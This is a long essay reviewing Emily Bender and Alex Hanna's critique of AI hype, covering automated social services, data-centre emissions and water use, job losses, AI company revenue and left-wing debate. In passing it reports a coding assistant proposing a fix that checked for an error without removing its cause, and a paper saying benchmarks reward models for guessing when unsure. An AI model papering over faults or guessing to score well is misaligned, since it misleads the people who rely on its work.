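In *Data Vampires*, Hanna discusses harms that don't depend on superhuman AI. She told Marx that automated systems are replacing social services, and gave three examples. The American company Hippocratic AI wants automated agents to take over the nursing work of checking on patients and following up. People who can't afford a lawyer may have legal software "foisted upon them". Border authorities make heavy use of biometrics and automated decisions, though Hanna noted that these are not necessarily generative AI.

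Another guest, Dan McQuillan of Goldsmiths in London, explains that such tools appeal to governments because AI makes it plausible that software could fill "the hole in health services or education", which spares politicians the harder job of paying for more staff. The harm therefore depends on what the software replaces. An automated call to a patient after an operation is probably better than no call, but it may be a loss if the hospital lays off the nurse who used to phone.

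In the April 2023 podcast episode, Hanna recalled a machine-written brief addressed to a Massachusetts court that had apparently not existed since the 1800s. A lawyer would have caught the error, but someone using the software because they have no lawyer might well file the brief and suffer the consequences.

Evidence from medicine has moved against Hanna and Bender's claim in *Scientific American* that language models lack "the ability to reason". In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80% and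 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence*.

These are large differences, and a patient with a puzzling illness should want a doctor to have such a system. But Hanna's complaint was about follow-up care, and these results don't settle it. The study's simulated cases did not include a frightened patient who says she is fine while slurring her words, and the study did not measure what happens when a health service uses software to employ fewer people.

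### What data centres use and emit

In October 2024, on episode 43 of their own podcast, Hanna and Bender (2024) read out a news report in which Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, argued against holding AI back for the sake of the climate. Schmidt said that "we're not going to hit the climate goals anyway" and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem. Bender responded that the problem already exists. Marx pointed out that Schmidt was speaking at a conference organised by a group he funds.

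They were harsher about *The Intelligence Age*, a blog post in which Altman predicts that "fixing the climate" and "the discovery of all of physics" will become commonplace. Hanna mocked the idea of physics as a progress bar. AI's recent mathematical proofs make Altman's hopes for discovery look less silly than they did then, but Hanna's other objection, that climate change is not a purely technical problem, still holds. A better battery design cuts emissions only after somebody builds the batteries and closes a power station.

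Schmidt's bet can be compared with estimates in the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025). The agency estimated that widespread use of existing AI applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, and it expected data centres' electricity use to cause about 0.3 billion tonnes that year. On those figures, AI could cut more emissions than it causes. But the agency also found nothing under way that would ensure such widespread use, while companies are already building the data centres.

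The three also discussed Microsoft's 2024 sustainability report. Companies sort their emissions into three scopes: scope 1 comes from fuel they burn themselves, scope 2 from the electricity they buy, and scope 3 from everything else in their supply chain, including the steel, concrete and chips in a new data centre. Between 2020 and 2023, Microsoft's scopes 1 and 2 together fell by 6.3%, scope 3 rose by 30.9%, and the total rose by 29.1%. Marx recalled this as five years' growth, but it took three. The total rose almost as much as scope 3 because scope 3 makes up 96% of it, according to the report. Microsoft had promised in 2020 to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030. In 2024 its president, Brad Smith, said that the "moon" in this "moonshot" had moved five times further away. Bender replied that the moon hadn't moved and that Microsoft had made some decisions.

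Google's emissions rose by 48%, another figure Marx cites, between 2019 and 2023.

Renewable energy certificates complicate even the 6.3% fall. A wind or solar farm receives a certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates, and its owner can sell the certificate separately from the electricity. Suppose a data centre uses 100,000 megawatt-hours a year from a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, for a total of 40,000 tonnes. If the company buys 80,000 certificates from a solar farm in another state, it may count that much of its electricity as emission-free under the accounting rules, so it reports 20,000 × 0.4 = 8,000 tonnes. The local power stations burn as much fuel as before, including at night, when the solar farm produces nothing. A researcher quoted in the third *Data Vampires* episode compares this to paying a fitter colleague for the right to say that you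 cycled to work.

In this example the emissions are 400% higher than the reported figure. The *Guardian* calculated a gap of 662% for data centres belonging to Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple, which would result from certificates covering about 87% of their electricity. The number is alarming but a poor measure of damage, because at 99% coverage it would be 9,900% even if the tonnes emitted had not changed. Certificates also do some good when their sale gets a new wind farm built. It would be more useful to compare the tonnes before certificates from year to year, and to have outsiders check them, as Bender suggested.

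The effects of water use are more local. Google's data centres used 29% of the water in The Dalles, Oregon, a figure released in 2022 after a year-long legal fight to keep it secret. The Dalles has only about 16,000 people, so the share would be tiny in a big city, but that doesn't help the residents. Bender pointed out that Microsoft's projects to replenish water do nothing for people near a data centre if the water goes somewhere else. The speakers were too suspicious of one Microsoft promise, that new data centres would use no water for cooling. Marx thought this probably meant offsets, but Microsoft explained that December that the design circulates the same water in a closed loop.

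The most quoted number in the series concerns single questions. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Marx that answering a question with a generative model took about 30 times as much energy as using an older model that picks the answer out of an existing text. That is a good reason not to use a chatbot as a calculator. But thirty times a very small amount can still be small. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as a television uses in nine seconds. (Google put the carbon at 0.03 grams, after counting its purchases of clean energy. On the invented grid above it would be about 0.1 grams.)

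Bender introduced episode 43 by multiplying a small environmental impact per query by ChatGPT's 200 million weekly users. At Google's figure for energy per prompt, a billion prompts a day would use about 0.09 terawatt-hours a year. The International Energy Agency estimated that all data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected them to use about 945 by 2030. Short text questions are a tiny part of that total. Training, video and agents that work for hours take far more energy than a short question, and much of what data centres do isn't AI. The environmental impact depends more on what companies build and how they power it than on anyone's individual questions.

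Hanna thinks much of this will outlast the boom. She told Marx that data centres are fixed assets, and that if demand for AI collapses, their owners will find something else to run in them rather than let them decay like dead shopping malls. Something similar happened with the fibre-optic cable that telecoms companies laid in the 1990s, which other firms bought cheaply after the crash and put to use. The chips in a data centre age within a few years, but the building and its grid connection can last for decades, as can a gas power station built to supply it.

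## May 2025: The AI Con and the claim that generative AI is not inevitable

By the time Marx interviewed Bender and Hanna together, for episode 277, the two had a book to discuss and a list of things they wanted people to do. Marx's notes link to a *New York Magazine* report on how students use ChatGPT. Hendrix (2025), in *Taking on the AI Con*, interviewed them on the day the episode came out and heard about the same report. That morning the House of Representatives had voted to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years. Hanna told him that educating policymakers had been "really awful", though the public was keen to listen. (The Senate later removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.)

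Bender and Hanna finished *The AI Con* in the autumn of 2024. Its first two chapters deal with hype in general and with machines that supposedly think. The next three cover work, social services, and then art, journalism and science. The sixth is about people who expect AI to save or destroy the world, and the last is about what to do.

### One name for five kinds of automation

Bender and Hanna call "AI" a marketing term. In their account, sellers use it when they would profit from persuading people that a program resembles a person. Nobody sells calculators as AI, though calculators are far better than people at arithmetic. They would rather talk about automation, and they sort it into five kinds:

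- making decisions about people, such as who gets bail, a loan or a benefit
- classifying things, as when police software matches a face to a driving licence
- recommending films, products or posts
- transcribing and translating
- generating text and images

Bender and Hanna argue that calling different technologies "AI" makes each look cleverer than it is. Someone who thinks the tool that sharpens her photos is the same thing as a chatbot that answers any question may also accept software that decides who gets benefits. The history partly supports their argument. When research funding for AI was scarce, companies that sold speech recognition and machine translation didn't call their products AI. The label spread in the 2010s, once investors wanted it.

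The technical part of this argument is now dated. One large model can transcribe a meeting, translate it, describe the photographs in the slides and draft the minutes, so "AI" refers to something more coherent than it used to. The practical part still holds, because a model that translates well may be terrible at deciding who should get bail.

The sixth chapter is about "boosters", who expect AI to bring abundance, and "doomers", who think it may kill everyone. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, recorded in autumn 2025, Bender said that both groups believe AI is real, imminent and inevitable, and that they hold "the same position with just a different twist at the end". Hanna added that they are often the same people. As an example, she said that *AI 2027*, a scenario with one ending in which humanity dies, has a lead author who works at OpenAI. That author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already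 left the company in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly.

People who campaign to ban superintelligence think governments can prevent it, so "inevitable" doesn't describe their view well. On that point they agree with Bender against the boosters. They do share the boosters' belief that very capable AI is possible and may come soon. Companies profit from that belief, but it could still be true.

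### The questions, applied to Block

Bender told Hendrix that anyone can question a piece of automation without knowing how it works inside. Block, the payments company behind the Square card reader and Cash App, is a good case to try this on. In February 2026 it laid off about 4,000 people, or 40% of its staff. On 31 March its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, and the investor Roelof Botha published *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, in which they claim that AI can do the coordinating that managers used to do. Bender and Hanna read much of it aloud that August in *Working 9 to Hype* (2026). The table applies Bender's questions to Block's plan.

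| Question | Block's plan |
|---|---|
| What does the software automate? | Passing information between teams, and choosing which financial products to offer a customer |
| What goes in? | Employees' messages, code, designs and plans; customers' payments |
| What comes out? | Context for staff deciding what to do next; offers such as a short-term loan to a restaurant before a slow season |
| Can you get from one to the other? | To a progress report or a sales forecast, yes; to whether the restaurant ought to borrow, not from payments alone |
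| Whose work does it depend on? | That of Block's staff, who leave the records it learns from |
| How did anyone evaluate it? | Dorsey and Botha say that Block is in the "early stages" and that parts will probably break |
| Who benefits? | Shareholders, and Block as the lender |
| Who might it harm? | The people laid off, the colleagues who take on their work, and merchants who accept expensive loans |
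| What can those people do about it? | Hard to say, since Dorsey and Botha present it as an advantage that no product manager decided on the offer |

Judged by these questions, part of the plan is sensible. A restaurant's past card payments show its slow seasons, so software can forecast the next one. But Dorsey and Botha write that people lie on surveys and that what they do with money is "the truth". Hanna replied that many people use Cash App because they have no bank account. Their payments show what was available to them, which may not be what they would have chosen.

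The answer about evaluation is the most damaging, because Block cut two-fifths of its staff before it had a finished system to test. Bender treats a missing answer as a strong reason to say no. She went further on the podcast, saying that companies lay people off to raise the share price and then claim that AI can do the work with fewer people, and "it's never true". The table doesn't support "never", because that is a claim about how much people can produce with these tools, and one company's plan cannot settle it.

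### Does AI replace jobs or make them worse?

Bender and Hanna predict that AI won't take your job but will make it "a lot shittier". Hanna told Hendrix that some workers have to closely supervise a chatbot or work around it, while others lose their jobs and the company then hires them back as gig workers. On one Microsoft project, she said, the company's coding assistant, Copilot, proposed a fix that checked for an error without removing its cause, and a developer had to work to get it to write tests. She also cited a Danish survey of 25,000 workers that, as she recalled, found either no real gain in productivity or gains outweighed by new tasks.

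Coding tools have improved a great deal since May 2025, so one clumsy fix from then is weak evidence about them now. In the notes to a May 2026 episode of *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, Bender and Hanna still promise to break down the "key myths" about AI making technology workers more productive. The reports they linked to that year are mixed. CircleCI, which sells software for testing and releasing code, claims that "the promised AI productivity boom isn't all hype", while Amazon found cases in which AI caused runaway spending on technology projects. CircleCI has a commercial interest in the answer, and AI could waste money on some projects while still helping with others.

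More code is also not the same as more finished work. If a team used AI to write three times as much code as before but released only a third more features, each feature would take more than twice as much code, and somebody would have to review all of it and decide what to ship. That would fit Hanna's description of people minding machines, but customers would still get a third more features.

Whether the developers' jobs get worse depends largely on their managers, who could demand twice the output or let people go home earlier.

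The evidence on layoffs is unclear too. Bender and Hanna cite a study that found companies mentioned AI in nearly 10% of their layoff plans in 2026, up to August. That figure could overstate AI's effect if executives blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway. It could also understate the effect, because it leaves out illustrators who lost clients and graduates who weren't hired.

AI can also lead to job losses when companies cut staff to pay for it. When Meta announced in 2026 that it would cut about 10% of its staff, its head of personnel wrote that the cuts would help "offset the other investments we're making". The company planned to spend between $125 billion and $145 billion that year, more than double what it spent the year before. Bender and Hanna reasonably read the memo to mean that Meta was cutting jobs to pay for data centres, not because software could do the work.

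Twenty-six of the people Meta selected have sued. They allege that the company ranked staff partly by keystrokes and use of AI tools, without adjusting for disability or for medical and family leave. Meta denies this and says people made the decisions. If the allegations are true, the harm came from crude scoring, and a better language model would not have prevented it.

### Promises, revenue and bills

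Marx's notes for episode 277 describe companies that "flounder under the weight of unmet promises". Hanna told KQED that autumn that OpenAI was taking in perhaps $10 billion a year, while it and four other companies were spending hundreds of billions on data centres. The gap was real, although she was comparing one company's revenue with five companies' spending, and four of the five have large profitable businesses to pay for it.

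AI laboratories' revenue has since grown by five to ten times a year, according to Dan Kagan-Kans in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* (February 2026). More than a billion people use AI. Hardly anyone would pay for these products at that rate if they were useless, so the business doesn't fit the strict sense of a con, in which the buyer gets nothing.

Marx said in March 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were losing money despite their revenue, and predicted that they would raise prices once customers couldn't do without them. Something like that price rise has already happened. According to 404 Media's *The AI Tokenpocalypse Is Here*, providers began charging companies by the token, and the companies scrambled to spend less. Some used a tool that makes a model talk like a caveman, because shorter answers cost less. These customers want AI enough to run up alarming bills, but there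 is a limit to what they will pay.

The economist Yanis Varoufakis endorsed *The AI Con* as protection against both utopian hype and dystopian dread. Nine months after the book came out, Varoufakis (2026), in *Can we escape AI slavery?*, asked whether AI is a bubble or is about to prove the naysayers wrong, and answered "yes to both". Both can be true because a technology can be useful even when its makers' shares are heavily overpriced, as railway investors discovered in the nineteenth century.

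### Ridicule, contracts and refusal

Besides asking questions, the book recommends "ridicule as praxis", or mockery as political action, and connection. Bender told KQED that through the podcast and the book, she and Hanna have found people who feel alone in a workplace where everyone else seems "completely gaga" for AI, and who can then find each other. That connection is a real benefit, and ridicule is useful too, since a joke can discredit a pompous press release faster than an essay can. But mockery suits some claims better than others. In August 2026, Bender and Hanna passed on mathematicians' complaints that OpenAI had announced new results without crediting the recent work those results drew on. The complaint is serious, but it doesn't make the results wrong, and a listener who comes for the jokes could easily miss the difference.

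Union contracts have done more. The Writers Guild of America won limits on AI in film and television writing after a 148-day strike in 2023, and Hanna listed later agreements at the publisher Ziff Davis and the legal news service Law360. Bender therefore counts laws that protect the right to organise as AI regulation. Hanna admits that few American workers belong to a union, so she also wants laws that cover everyone. California's legislature passed a "no robo bosses" bill to restrict automated decisions about workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and campaigners are now seeking similar restrictions city by city.

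Bender is stricter about personal use than the book's questions require. She accepts automatic transcription, because a journalist can check the transcript against the recording. The book also accepts spell-checkers and software that helps radiologists decide where to look. But she told KQED that she sees no reasonable uses for chatbots like ChatGPT, even leaving aside the harm to workers and the environment. In her example, an old-fashioned search on a medical question returns links to a hospital, a celebrity doctor and a patients' forum. The reader learns which to trust and may meet people with the same illness. A chatbot blends the sources into one answer, so the reader loses the chance to do either.

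This describes a drawback well but doesn't establish that it always outweighs the benefit. Someone who just wants a spreadsheet formula isn't missing out on a community. Many chatbots now link to their sources, so a reader can still visit the forum.

Her argument is much stronger for schools. Teachers set essays because writing them makes students think, she told Hendrix, not to keep "the world's supply of student essays topped up". If so, a better chatbot makes the problem worse, since it lets students skip more of the thinking. Hanna avoids the word "cheating" because it blames students who may have jobs and too many classes, and she wants teachers to redesign their courses. That takes time, and universities that rely on badly paid temporary lecturers have given them little of it.

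### What could be inevitable?

Bender tells people to reject the "inevitability narrative" because "the future is not written". Her argument is easier to judge once it is clear what is supposed to be inevitable.

People have already downloaded capable generative AI models that run on their own machines, and no election will remove them. Companies are less certain to build more powerful models, because training them takes enormous amounts of money, chips and electricity, and governments can restrict all of these.

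Bender is right that universal adoption of generative AI is not inevitable. Bender and Hanna's podcast notes link to reports from 2026 that Norway nearly banned AI in elementary schools, that New York City banned it in schools, and that Minnesota outlawed apps that make fake nude pictures of real people. None of these places had to wait for the technology to fail before restricting it. Refusing is harder for someone whose employer demands twice the output, or for a school that depends on a supplier. One of the linked reports is headlined "Google Will Turn Off Search for Schools That Reject AI".

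The fight over data centres has also made the question of who decides concrete. CUNY TV's *The Data Center Revolt* (2026) presents the fight as neither a Republican nor a Democratic issue, and cites a 2025 Pew study in which only 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect over the next 20 years. In Festus, Missouri, residents voted out council members who had approved a data centre. Denmark passed an emergency law that puts data centres last in the queue for the electricity grid.

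In the notes to their episode of 16 November 2026, Bender and Hanna write that American voters had "widely rejected AI boosters and data center buildout" in that month's elections. The notes sum up the results of votes on data centres as "NO on data centers". Those results are much easier to interpret than votes for Congress, because people choose a candidate for many reasons.

If a town refuses a data centre, the company may just build it in the next county. But enough refusals raise the cost of building, and a national grid law like Denmark's is harder to avoid. These votes show that where and how fast companies build depends partly on people who don't work for them, though they don't show that people can stop AI altogether.

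### Is the left dismissing AI?

Reviewers mostly liked *The AI Con*. *The Guardian* called it "refreshingly sarcastic", and *Publishers Weekly* called it a "scathing takedown". Timnit Gebru's praise on the cover counts for less because she runs the institute where Hanna works.

The most substantial attack is Kagan-Kans's essay. He argues that left-wing writers have taken from Bender the idea that AI is only autocomplete, and so regard questions about its abilities as settled. He compares this to climate sceptics' old point that carbon dioxide makes up just 0.04% of the atmosphere. The figure is correct, but you can't tell from it how much heat the gas traps, just as you can tell little about what a model can do from the fact that it predicts the next word. Bender also replaces "AI" with "mathy maths" to make questions sound absurd. Kagan-Kans replies that "Can mathy maths help us make better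 decisions?" is a perfectly good question, and that the answer is almost certainly yes.

Kagan-Kans is right about capabilities. He quotes the magazine *n+1*, which predicted in autumn 2025 that progress would stall, weeks before three much stronger models came out. He is less convincing when he mocks the idea that bosses will replace workers with something that can't do the job. A company can save money with a worse service if its customers have nowhere else to go. The journalist Kelly Hayes also raises the possibility, in *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, that AI could transform workplaces without being especially good at the work. Still, how well it works affects how long the change lasts, because employers have much less reason to reverse an experiment that succeeds than one that fails.

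Gita Jackson, co-founder of the games and culture site Aftermath, wrote an angry reply and discussed it with Marx in the Tech Won't Save Us episode *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology* (2026). Jackson likes plenty of technology, including mRNA vaccines and high-speed trains, and objects to treating support for Silicon Valley's finances as support for technology. Marx said the left has examined generative AI and concluded that it is "a social cancer". Jackson's best point is that people don't need to understand neural networks to oppose AI, because seeing employers use it to get rid of people is enough.

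Both then weakened their case by making claims about the technology anyway. Jackson said that the companies' product doesn't function, which was plainly wrong by March 2026. Marx said that OpenAI had "basically admitted" in a study that false answers are there to stay. The company's 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues nearly the opposite, that models could decline to answer when unsure but common tests reward them for guessing.

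Other writers on the left disagreed about tactics. Brian Merchant, a journalist who writes about workers and technology, answered Kagan-Kans with *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy urged progressives to "get our story straight". The November results suggest Merchant was right about the public mood. But Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, had told Kagan-Kans that the voters he meets worry about what AI can do and don't dismiss it. People can oppose a data centre because they think AI is a fraud, think it will take their jobs, or live next to the site.

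Another left-wing position is constructive and assumes that AI works. In AlgorithmWatch's *Why left-wing parties are not pushing for GenAI*, the political scientist Alex Williams said that full automation in the public interest would need public control, "presumably via the state or a supranational institution". European governments ran radio and television that way for decades.

Bender and Hanna's views have not moved closer to those of their critics. When Senator Bernie Sanders, whom Kagan-Kans praises for taking AI seriously, held a panel on AI's existential threat, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) described the panel as part of his "descent into doomerism". Their podcast notes from that autumn list the economist Daron Acemoglu's rejection of the "stochastic parrots" framing under "Fresh AI Hell", the segment for the week's worst news. In the 16 November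 episode, they criticise leading Democrats for responding to the elections by courting the technology industry and "AI safety" "grifters". Yet some of those campaigners also want limits on AI companies, and a bill to slow data centre construction would need votes from both people who fear AI and people who think it is a con.
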